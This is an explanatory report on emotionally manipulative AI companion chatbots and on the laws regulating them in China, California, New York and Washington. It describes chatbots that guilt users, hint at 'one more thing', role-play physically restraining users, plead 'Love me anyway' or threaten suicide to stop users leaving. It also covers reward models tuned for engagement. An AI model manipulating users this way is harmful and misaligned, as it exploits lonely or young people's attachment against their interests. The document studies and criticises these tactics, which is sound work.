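If real customers react as these participants did, complaints and cancellations would push operators to remove companions that refuse to let users leave and keep those that hint at one more thing to tell them, the tactic that held people longest. However, the participants were imagining an app, and many may never have used a companion. Someone who has subscribed for two years might be much more forgiving, or much more easily hurt.

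### Whether it helps to see through the tactic

In 2026 the researchers announced a finding that could matter for disclosure laws. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the summary of an April webinar, states that "perceived manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement" and calls this "an important cognitive defense". HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) repeats the claim for a talk in August. If the claim is right, a notice such as "this reply is meant to keep you here" might protect companion users better than "this is an AI", and it would at least tell many of them something they don't already know.

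Neither summary gives figures or describes the test, and the full October 2025 manuscript contains no such test. The manuscript's other results are mixed.

The emotional neglect reply supports the claim. When Jessie told people that she existed solely for them, curiosity reduced their engagement instead of increasing it, which the researchers attribute to her seeming needy. The total effect on engagement was still positive, but it was the smallest of the five. Karpas reports a similar explanation from De Freitas, that people often recognise guilt and coercion and guard against them, so these tactics work less well than fear of missing out.

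Obvious manipulation sometimes kept users longer than subtle manipulation. Physical restraint provoked the most objections but still kept people chatting for 63 seconds, 20 seconds longer than premature exit, which hardly bothered anyone. Anger may explain this. A warning that makes users less curious could also make them angrier, and they might then send more messages, though they probably wouldn't stay much longer.

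In the final experiment, participants rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as significantly more manipulative than a neutral one, yet were no more inclined to stop using the app. They recognized the manipulation, at least once the researchers asked about it, so a notice would have to do more than point it out.

The strongest support for telling users which tactic the chatbot is using is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on political persuasion. Showing people the chatbot's instructions weakened its influence, but an AI label did not. The experiment does not show that a warning would work on someone who is fond of the chatbot.

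IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes how hard it was for Martin, a Danish man in his fifties, to end a relationship with an AI character called Quinn. The chatbot sent him the plea "Love me anyway", and when he asked whether staying was healthy, it dismissed the question with an obscenity. Martin knew that software was generating the messages, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. He did leave, and afterwards he shook, cried and slept badly. Understanding what was happening may have helped him leave, but it did not prevent his distress.

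Software could deliver such warnings without the operator's help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents interfaces that detect manipulative patterns in a conversation and help the user defend against them. Its test conversations covered planning a trip and preparing a work presentation, and the scripted patterns included hollow flattery and a chatbot's claims to remember physical sensations. A goodbye to a romantic chatbot partner would be a harder test, since the user may not want a second program to interrupt.

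A trial could settle much of this. Researchers could repeat the experiment with regular companion users and randomly give them no notice, a reminder that the companion is an AI, or a warning that it may hint at something unsaid to keep them chatting. A fourth group, whose companion simply said goodbye, would let researchers measure how much of the benefit of a plain goodbye a warning can provide.

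### Designed or learned

De Freitas and colleagues could observe what the apps wrote but not why. An operator might have instructed its chatbot to delay users, or training for engagement might have favoured clingy replies without anyone intending it. The chatbot might also have picked up such lines from the fiction and human conversation in its training data. Raffaele Ciriello, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told IBTimes UK that chatbots generate responses from learned patterns and do not consciously choose to reject anyone.

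The audit gives some reason to doubt that operators had carefully tuned their farewells. If they had tested which replies kept users chatting longest, fear of missing out should have been the most common tactic. It appeared less than half as often as premature exit, which worked much worse. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, despite its history of choosing replies for engagement. However, the researchers reached Chai's chatbots through a software connection instead of the app, and it is unclear whether the company selects replies the same way there.

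Some of the lines may reflect how the characters were written. The researchers picked popular characters at random on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A jealous vampire character who bars the door may be behaving as its creator wrote it, in a way its fans enjoy. A user who asked for that scene is in a different position from one who only wants to go to bed, but an operator could serve both by letting the chatbot drop the role when someone says goodbye.

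Industry habit may also play a part. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that humanlike cues have become so normal in companion design that designers may not see them as an ethical problem. The cause makes little difference to the user, and the definition of dark patterns cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, does not depend on the designer's intent either. An operator can check whether its own app does this by repeating the audit, which needs only a language model, a list of goodbyes and someone to read the replies.

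### What happens in longer relationships

The experiments provide little evidence about attached users. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most, were paid to take part, and said goodbye when a pop-up prompted them rather than for reasons of their own. An extra minute of chat is also minor in itself, and the studies did not track whether repeated farewells of this kind affected participants' sleep, spending or other relationships.

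Guilt is the tactic most likely to affect existing users differently from new ones. It had no detectable effect on people who had just met Jessie. But HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, which summarises a later paper by De Freitas, explains that companions seem to need care as well as give it, so users can come to feel responsible for them. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* reports that researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff found signs of this among existing users when they analysed 1,131 Reddit posts about Replika and surveyed 610 American adults. Users felt more vulnerable when a companion seemed to need them or made them feel obliged to stay. Those who felt more vulnerable also reported lower well-being, though the study can't show which came first.

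*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) followed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions through diaries and interviews. In the most alarming case, IBTimes UK reports, a companion threatened suicide after its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common such pressure is, but participants described forms of it that an audit of goodbyes would miss.

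Some of that pressure comes before anyone says goodbye. Participants described "endless coaxing", in which the companion ended every message with another question. One man said he felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better. That might have been a natural place to stop, but his companion asked him to say more about how he felt now and added that it had all the time in the world for him. The questions may also have made it a good listener. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations, found that Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present when users were vulnerable, while GPT-4.1 tended to give advice.

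Other pressure comes after the goodbye. When one participant left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and added, "tonight, when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went." The message gave him a reason to come back that evening, but it didn't delay his leaving, and it would probably have passed the audit as harmless. It would be hard to forbid because a good friend might say the same thing.

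No independent team appears to have repeated the farewell audit, which dates from May 2025 or earlier. Operators have had time to change their chatbots since then, and Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy, according to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*. A new audit should include both new accounts and accounts with a long history. In exploratory comparisons, *When Chatbots Accommodate* found that the same platform seemed to respond differently depending on users' psychological risks and their bond with the companion, so a new account may not receive the same replies as a devoted user.

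## Rights to leave: exit rules, cancellation and deletion

Even if a companion chatbot lets a user say goodbye without pleading with her to stay, it can send her a notification the next morning, and the operator will renew her subscription at the end of the month. Most laws on leaving make it easier to stop a chat or a payment, but users can find it much harder to go through with deleting the companion. China adopted the most direct exit rule in 2026, when it forbade operators to obstruct a user who asks to stop. However, the best-documented response to the new regime is that large companies closed their companion features, so users who had not asked to leave lost their companions.

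### Four ways of leaving

| What the user does | What ends | What may continue | What it can cost her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends a conversation | The current chat | The companion, its memory, notifications and payments | Little, unless the chatbot pleads with her |
| Turns off a feature | Memory or notifications, for example | The companion and payments | Continuity, if she turns off memory |
| Cancels payment | Future charges and paid features | The account and a free version of the companion | The kind of relationship she was paying for |
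| Deletes the account | The companion and its history | Payments through an app store | The companion, usually for good |

Removing the app from a phone doesn't delete the account. If the user subscribed through Apple's or Google's app store, she also has to cancel there. Since 2022 Apple has required apps that let people create an account to let them delete it from inside the app, so iPhone apps with accounts should at least have a deletion option.

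The product's design determines what users lose at each step of leaving. Replika has reserved some relationship types for paying users, so a subscriber who cancels to save $20 a month may have to change their chatbot's role from husband back to friend.

### What China's exit rule requires

Five Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction. Article 19 of the final text requires operators to provide a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to leave by on-screen control, voice or typed keyword, the operator must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the interaction (full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*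 (2026)).

This rule comes close to banning manipulative farewells, and it protects adults as well as children. In the United States, Oregon and Washington have passed laws against messages that simulate abandonment, but these protect only minors and don't take effect until January 2027, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

It is less clear whether "I should get some sleep" counts as a request to exit. Article 19's list of methods is open-ended, so a regulator could treat any plain goodbye as a request. An operator could argue that its duty begins only when the user presses the button or types the designated word. That reading would exclude most of the goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, because people seldom use commands to say goodbye to a companion. Neither reading would cover a chatbot that ends every message with another question,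 or one that lets the user leave but asks her to come back tonight.

Article 18 requires the operator to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, in a pop-up or in the conversation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. The reminder comes an hour earlier than California's and covers adults, but it too may miss people who chat in short sessions.

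Under the same article, an operator that finds a user becoming excessively dependent or addicted must also remind the user, by pop-up or another prominent method, that AI generated the content. The measures do not define the signs of dependence or specify how often operators should check for them. Operators that profit from heavy use have a reason not to check carefully.

The content of the notice is also poorly matched to the problem of dependence. Liu Xiaochun, an associate professor quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), said that users who begin to confuse virtual connections with real relationships should see a reminder that "This is a machine, not a real person." But the evidence on disclosure suggests that people can become dependent on a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

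Two broader prohibitions matter more than the notices, at least on paper. Article 8 bars operators from inducing dependence by catering to users excessively at the expense of their real relationships, and Article 10 bars them from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Both rules apply to the operator's conduct, regardless of what the user notices or does. But they are vague, and Just Security points out that the safety assessments operators must file have no separate category for emotional dependence. A regulator would have to infer it from figures such as time spent.

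The fines are small. An operator that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order the operator to stop the service, which is a far greater threat to a large company.

### How the largest companies responded

On 3 July, ByteDance told users of Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, that it would close the feature for creating custom characters on the day the rules took effect (The Next Web, 2026). Alibaba announced the same for Qwen, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. According to Just Security, Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though many of these users probably never created a companion.

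The rules did not require these closures. NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken* explains that the rules forbid virtual partners and relatives only for minors. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that the companies cited uncertainty about how to comply, because the authorities had not yet published detailed standards. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, gave a commercial explanation, saying that companions consumed resources and carried high risk for a low return. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that offers companions as a side feature has little reason to work out how to detect dependence when it can close the feature instead.

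Doubao's users could save their chats until 15 October, after which they could no longer view or recover them in the app (Yicai's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026)). Qwen's feature, by contrast, shut down at once, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Article 20 of the measures requires advance notice of a closure where possible but sets no minimum period, so less than two weeks' notice was enough.

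Article 16 gives users the right to copy and delete their chat records. The companies suggested that users take screenshots or export the text. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged 280,000 messages with her chatbot boyfriend on Doubao, which would take 28,000 screenshots to copy at ten messages per screen.

ByteDance also directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app, where basic chat is free and advanced features cost money. In Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, Just Security found only a statement that the app "may" verify a user's age. The app's restricted mode for minors turned on if users identified themselves as minors. Otherwise, users or their guardians could choose whether to turn it on. Smaller companion apps also kept running. The closure therefore moved some people from a general assistant to an app built entirely around companionship,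 which was not obviously easier to leave.

Little evidence yet shows how the exit and reminder rules work in the apps that stayed open. Lin Jing, a 20-year-old student, told a reporter that pop-ups now show her how long she has chatted each day, so she doesn't lose track of time (Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*). A daily total is more useful than the law's minimum because it also counts short sessions. But Lin is one user, quoted in a state-run newspaper, and her account doesn't show whether she chats less.

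Researchers could test the exit rule more directly by repeating the farewell audit on Xingye, a Chinese companion app run by MiniMax. Its international version is Talkie, one of the two worst performers in the original audit. Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to apply to services offered outside China. If Xingye now accepted users' goodbyes and Talkie still did not, that would be fairly good evidence that the rule had changed Xingye's behaviour, although the two apps may differ in other ways.

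### Cancelling a subscription in the United States

American law on leaving a service mostly concerns money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, adopted a "click to cancel" rule in October 2024. The rule would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up, and to offer cancellation through the same medium, so that someone who subscribed online could also cancel online.

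In July 2025, days before the main provisions were due to apply, the federal Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule on procedural grounds. The FTC had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives required for any amendment likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The judges did not decide whether companies should have to make cancellation easy.

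An older statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, still requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC can enforce it in court, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard for them to cancel. "Simple" is less precise than "as easy as signing up", and a company may have to lose a lawsuit before it learns what the statute requires. The FTC invited comments on a petition for a new rule in December 2025. Some states have gone further. California, for example, has required companies since July 2025 to let customers cancel in the medium they used to subscribe.

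Even the annulled rule would have only partly protected companion users. It would not have helped people who use a free version, who include many teenagers. The FTC had also dropped a proposal to stop sellers from pitching offers to departing customers who hadn't agreed to hear them. A companion's operator can try to keep a customer with expressions of affection from the chatbot, where an ordinary company might offer three months at half price. Cancellation law barely covers messages in which a chatbot asks a user not to let it go.

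### Why an easy button may not make leaving easy

Cancellation rules are designed for customers who want to leave but are obstructed by the seller. With a companion chatbot, the prospect of losing the companion is also an obstacle. When the Soulmate app closed in 2023, one of the users who contacted Jaime Banks felt that he was losing the love of his life.

Replika's users went through something similar in February 2023 without losing their accounts. The company removed erotic role play from the app, and many users complained that their companions had turned cold or become someone else. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. The following month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, a later study by De Freitas and colleagues, describes what users experienced as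 "identity discontinuity", meaning that the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. A change to one feature can therefore feel like losing the whole companion, so settings that turn off memory or personality in one step call for caution.

The Chinese closures caused the same kind of grief among more recent users. Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing a boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words in two years. Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’* that she never got to say goodbye. Yan felt unable to go on living, according to the syndicated report in NDTV Profit. Journalists sought out these users because they were upset, so their accounts cannot show how common such reactions were, but they do show that a shutdown can be dangerous for some users.

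All these people lost a companion against their will, and someone who chooses to leave may feel relief instead. But choosing to leave can still hurt, as Martin found when he left his chatbot Quinn. A person can also want to leave a companion and want it back. A woman named Chen told Sixth Tone that she had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The chatting became an addiction and kept her from moving on. Yet when the character disappeared, she moved its data to Maoxiang, paid for another copy on a different platform, and said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

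An exit button would probably have done little for Chen, since she could have stopped at any time and did not. The forced closure did not free her either. But Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, found the withdrawal so painful that she resolved not to invest her emotions in AI again and to take up hobbies instead. A 16-year-old boy who had used Doubao to pass the time and talk through problems simply stopped. Removing a companion may end a light habit fairly easily but lead strongly attached users to look for another product.

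Operators can make deletion harder through what they write on the screen. Character.AI users have circulated screenshots of an account-deletion warning that listed shared love and memories among the things they would lose. A warning is useful because deletion is permanent and people sometimes press the wrong button, but a plain list of the characters and chats that will be deleted would be enough. Mentioning love adds no information about what the button does, and it appeals to the same feeling that makes users hesitate.

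### Why opt-outs reach few people

Most users never reach a deletion screen or even a settings menu. An opt-out leaves the operator's choice in place for everyone who does nothing, and research on defaults suggests that many users will do nothing even when changing the setting is effortless.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested this with organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group read that they had moved to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up, and could confirm or change that status. A second group read that everyone was a donor unless they declined. A third group had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one click.

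| Default | Chose to be a donor | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not a donor | 42% | 58% |
| Donor | 82% | 18% |
| None | 79% | 21% |

The same question produced almost twice as many donors when donation was the default. People given no default answered much like those who had to opt out, which suggests that many of those who had to opt in would have agreed to donate if someone had made them decide.

The choice was hypothetical and did not involve chatbots, so the percentages do not apply to them. But the general effect is well established. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 experiments and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The effect varied widely, and a few defaults had no effect.

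Johnson and Goldstein suggest three reasons why defaults persist. Changing them takes effort, people may read them as a recommendation, and giving up what one already has feels like a loss. With a companion chatbot, that loss grows over time. A user who turns off memory on the first day loses nothing, because the companion has no memories of her yet, but after a year she loses a companion that remembers her mother's death. If the operator turns memory on at the start, she has little reason to think about the setting while she would lose little by changing it, and a strong reason to leave it on later.

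A forced choice at sign-up would avoid this without deciding for her. The app could ask whether she wants the companion to remember their conversations and whether it may send messages when she is away, with no answer preselected. The phrasing would still matter, because a question like "Would you like me to remember you?" is hard to refuse.

### What a better exit could include

Companion apps could keep memory and notifications off until the user asks for them. This default would favor users who want less contact, and California's 2026 replacement law also addresses defaults of this kind. However, some users would have a worse product for weeks before they found the setting. No published trial appears to have tested whether people who start without memory find a companion easier to leave.

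China requires operators to let users copy their chats, and Doubao let people export them as text. Evangeline Qi, 24, worked with a friend to extract her AI boyfriend's memories and rebuild him elsewhere. She compared the result to a long-distance relationship and was willing to forgive him for forgetting a few things. Chen found that her copies never felt the same. An export includes the chats but not the model that wrote them, and Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers are not connected. Portability also helps users change operators more than it helps them stop using companions. This benefits someone who wants to keep her companion but leave a manipulative company, though it may prolong the attachment of someone who wants to leave both.

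**A gradual end.** Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. Character.AI planned to lower minors' daily limit in steps before its ban, and Doubao kept old chats readable for three months. Neither company appears to have published a comparison with an abrupt ending. The Chinese closures offered a chance for one, because Qwen's users lost their companions immediately while Doubao's had time to save theirs. Researchers could survey both groups about who was still grieving in October and who had moved to another companion, though they would need to allow for differences between the two apps' users.

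An operator could suspend users' accounts for 30 days, with no messages or charges, and then delete them unless the users returned. Users could then leave without having to delete their companion immediately. The delay could also work against them, because one lonely night during the suspension would be enough to undo the decision. It would be better to offer immediate deletion as well and let users choose.

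Limits that take effect the next day are the best-tested idea, although the test was on phones and social media. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave American smartphone users an app that let them set daily time limits for other apps, starting the following day. People with access to the limits used social media and similar apps about 16% less, and nobody had to give up an app.

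## California's 2026 replacement: time limits and banned chatbot behaviour

From July 2027, California will limit how long children can use companion chatbots, and only a parent will be able to change the limits, whereas the smartphone users in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment chose their own. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, allows a child one hour per session and two hours per day by default. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, claiming to have feelings or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

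These rules apply to the operator, so they can protect a child who ignores every notice. But studies of gaming restrictions in China and South Korea suggest that time limits achieve little where children can pass as adults. The act also leaves adults with the weak protections they already had.

### From a veto to Adam's Law

SB 1119 grew out of AB 1064, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 because he feared it could lead to a total ban. His concern had some basis, since AB 1064 applied to chatbots based on what they could do, and a determined user can get most language models to write almost anything. In his veto message, he promised to work with legislators on another bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

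Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots that would have bypassed the legislature. Child safety and civil society groups criticised the measure and the way its sponsors had proposed it. Signatories of an open letter objected to OpenAI writing its own regulations, and the advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". The sponsors put the measure on hold, and legislators built on its framework instead.

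The result is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI publicly supported it on the day Newsom signed it. At the signing, Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, said that California could not give children this technology and "place the burden on kids to defend themselves against it" (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*).

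SB 1119 avoids the problem Newsom saw in AB 1064 by judging operators on their precautions. An operator may offer a companion chatbot to a 14-year-old even if it could conceivably flatter her too much, as long as the operator has taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

### What operators must do for children

| | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (from July 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | One hour per session, two hours per day |
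| Break reminder | Every three hours | "Usage reminders", with no set interval |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Every three hours | "Periodically" during extended interactions |
| Push notifications | Allowed | Off |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Allowed | Off, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Who can change the defaults | Not specified | A parent with a linked account |

The rule on notifications addresses what draws a child back to the chatbot, which break reminders do not. A message saying that the companion misses her can bring a child back however short her last session was. An earlier draft banned notifications only at night and during school hours, but the final act requires them to be off at all times unless a parent turns them on.

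For younger children, operators must turn off what the act calls persistent conversational memory, the use of earlier conversations in later ones. From age 16, users may reopen an old conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The operator may also give these users full memory by default if it has effective controls to stop that memory from weakening its safety measures, for example by bringing up risky topics again. The definition excludes information needed to keep a child safe, so a chatbot with memory turned off can still retain the information that a child is in danger.

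The act also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. This is more direct than New York's notice that a companion cannot feel emotion, because an operator can display that notice while its chatbot claims to be lonely.

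The wording on flattery became narrower before the bill passed. The June draft targeted "excessively sycophantic" replies. Business groups called the term pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked lawmakers to prohibit specific conduct instead. The final act refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Such praise is easier to recognise in a transcript, but the wording may not cover a chatbot that agrees with a teenager that all her friends have turned against her. That reply contains no praise, but it could do more harm than calling her poem brilliant.

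Operators may still use a reward model like Chai's with children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked lawmakers to ban unpredictable rewards and training on children's conversations. The final act has no express ban on either. It does limit the use of children's personal information to a few purposes, such as providing a service the child requested, and an operator would struggle to argue that providing the service requires studying a child's chats to keep her typing. But the operator could train the reward model on adults' conversations and then use it to choose replies for children.

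Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without having to prove harm. If an operator negligently failed to apply the time limit to 10,000 children, it could owe up to $50 million. Families can sue too, but only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

### The five-hour user under the new limits

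A 15-year-old who chats for five hours in six 50-minute sessions might never see a reminder under SB 243. Under SB 1119, the operator must stop her after 120 minutes, 20 minutes into her third session, unless a parent has raised the limit.

SB 1119 does not define a "continuous" session either, but this matters less than it did because the daily limit applies however she divides her time. An operator cannot avoid that limit by restarting the count whenever she closes the app. If an operator treated her sessions as one, it would have to stop her ten minutes into the second, or just as the second began if it also counted her ten-minute pauses. The act does not specify how long she must then wait before starting again.

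She can get around the limit by switching to another operator's app, because the daily total covers only the chatbots one operator controls. If she spent two hours on each of three operators' apps, she would chat for six hours, an hour more than before.

Most teenagers would probably not reach the limit on a typical day, since those in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey spent about an hour with AI. The committee's analysis cites no study to support a limit of one hour or two. This is a weakness, but any fixed limit would share it, because researchers have not established how much use is harmful. Allowing parents to change the limit partly addresses the problem.

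### Six months without the old or the new rules

The three-hour reminder will disappear before the time limits begin. SB 1119 rewrites the section of SB 243 that contained the duties towards known minors and leaves those duties out. This change takes effect on 1 January 2027 because it has no delayed start, but the sections with the new defaults and conduct rules become operative on 1 July. National Law Review also reports that the law takes effect in January but most of its requirements start in July.

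From January to June, these Californian laws will not require operators to remind children to take a break or to take measures to protect them from sexually explicit images. Operators will have to tell a child that the chatbot is an AI only where they would have to tell an adult. The suicide protocol will stay in force throughout. The duty to determine users' ages seems to begin in January, because its section sets no later date, but operators will have few new protections to apply to the children they identify.

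The gap looks like an accident. TechNet had complained that the draft and SB 243 would impose different standards for notifying minors, and committee staff suggested that the author align the two laws. Deleting the old duties removed the conflict, but lawmakers did not delay the deletion until the new duties applied.

Losing the reminder may make little practical difference, since few sessions last three hours, but losing the rule on explicit images is more serious. Operators can keep both protections voluntarily, and those with users nationwide have some reason to, because New York and Washington will have new rules for minors in force from 1 January.

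### Washington's rule on manipulation and New York's longer list

In April the law firm Morgan Lewis warned companies in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) that complying with California's existing law would not be enough in Washington and Oregon, because they also restrict manipulative engagement techniques. SB 1119 brings California closer to those two states. New York then went further in Article 48 of its General Business Law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October.

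| | California, SB 1119 | New York, Article 48 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2027 for most duties | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time limit for minors | Yes, by default | No | No |
| AI notice to minors | Periodically | Every three hours, under the older Article 47 | Every hour |
| Age check | Required, unless everyone gets the child version | Required before an adult gets the banned features | Not required |
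| Who can go to court | Public prosecutors and harmed children | The attorney general | Includes private claimants |

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in the version the House passed, has the clearest rule on farewells. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent eight manipulative techniques with minors, including simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment after a user indicates that she wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete her account. The Senate later amended the bill, but the enacted law keeps the rule on manipulative techniques, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

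This rule covers the emotional neglect tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found, but it may miss the tactic that kept people chatting longest, which was appealing to their curiosity. A chatbot that tells a child it has "one more thing" to say before she goes does not claim to be sad or mention a break. Regulators in California and Washington could argue that the hint discourages her from stopping. The argument may be easier in Washington, because Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* describes that state's list of banned tactics as non-exhaustive. New York bans "emotional appeals", which might not include appeals to curiosity.

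The three states' laws also differ on the companion that asks a user to come back tonight and tell it how her studying went. Washington's list includes prompting a minor to return for companionship, which fits this message well. California's act refers to suggesting that she needs to return "frequently", and an operator could argue that an invitation for one evening does not do that.

New York's law has the widest reach. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, except certain business, research and customer-service tools. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that this includes chatbots not marketed as companions. The law bans twelve kinds of feature for minors, including outputs that imply a personal relationship, present the chatbot's "personal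 opinions", flatter the user or bring up the user's emotions unprompted. Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026).

The Californian committee noted that New York's bill builds on the language of AB 1064, so part of the approach Newsom rejected is now law there. New York parents cannot relax these rules for their children, but Californian parents can lift the time limit and turn memory back on.

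New York's memory rule has no exception for safety, which could put minors at risk. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their health, well-being or personal life in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This prevents the chatbot from exploiting old confidences. But if a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question about pills on Wednesday, the chatbot may not use Monday's message, even though it could reveal the danger. New York's attorney general can write rules to implement the law, and an early one should make clear that operators may use such information to protect a child.

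### What happened when governments limited gaming

No published study appears to have tested a legal time limit on companion chatbots. The nearest comparison is video games. In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. David Zendle, Catherine Flick and colleagues examined the limits' effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), using records of more than 7 billion hours of play.

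Heavy gaming did not fall after the rule. An account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week as before, but the researchers did not consider this a meaningful increase because they had decided in advance that a ratio below 2 would be too small to matter.

The study is limited evidence about children because its records did not separate them from adults. If one heavy player in 20 was under 18 and the rule made all of those minors stop, heavy play would have fallen by only 5% overall. The study is good evidence against a large effect on gaming as a whole, but it cannot rule out a large effect on a small group of children.

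Figures from Tencent, China's largest games company, suggest the opposite. In 2021 the government tightened the rule to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent playing its games in China that September, down from 6.4% a year earlier. The company checked players' identities and used facial recognition to catch children on adult accounts, but any child who got past these checks would have been counted as an adult.

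In November 2011, South Korea began blocking children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, estimated that the ban increased sleep by only about a minute and a half. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, judged its effect on internet use practically insignificant. Children could get around the ban by using a parent's identity number or by playing mobile games, most of which were exempt. South Korea ended the ban at the start of 2022 but kept a scheme that lets families request a limit.

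These results suggest that a limit can reduce use on accounts a company knows belong to children, but much of the effect may disappear when children can use other accounts or products. California's limit covers phones as well as computers, while South Korea's mostly left out phones, but California's age checks will be much weaker than Tencent's.

Companion chatbots also differ from games because their memory of past conversations normally discourages users from starting again elsewhere. SB 1119 turns that memory off for most children, so they have less to lose by opening a second account. An adult account would also offer them memory, notifications and unlimited time.

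California may learn little about whether its limits work. Operators do not need an independent audit until 2029, and those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many dedicated companion apps probably earn less than that, so the first audits may mostly cover large companies with general-purpose chatbots. The June draft would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final act dropped that provision.

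### Finding out who is a child

SB 243 gave operators a reason to avoid learning their users' ages, and SB 1119 removes it. An operator that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the child protections, and it may not lift the default limits for a user until it actually knows that the user is an adult.

California's main method of checking age collects little personal information. From 2027, under a separate 2025 law, a parent setting up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age bracket. The device then sends apps the user's bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult) without a name or identity document. This largely answers the objection that protecting children requires every adult to upload a passport.

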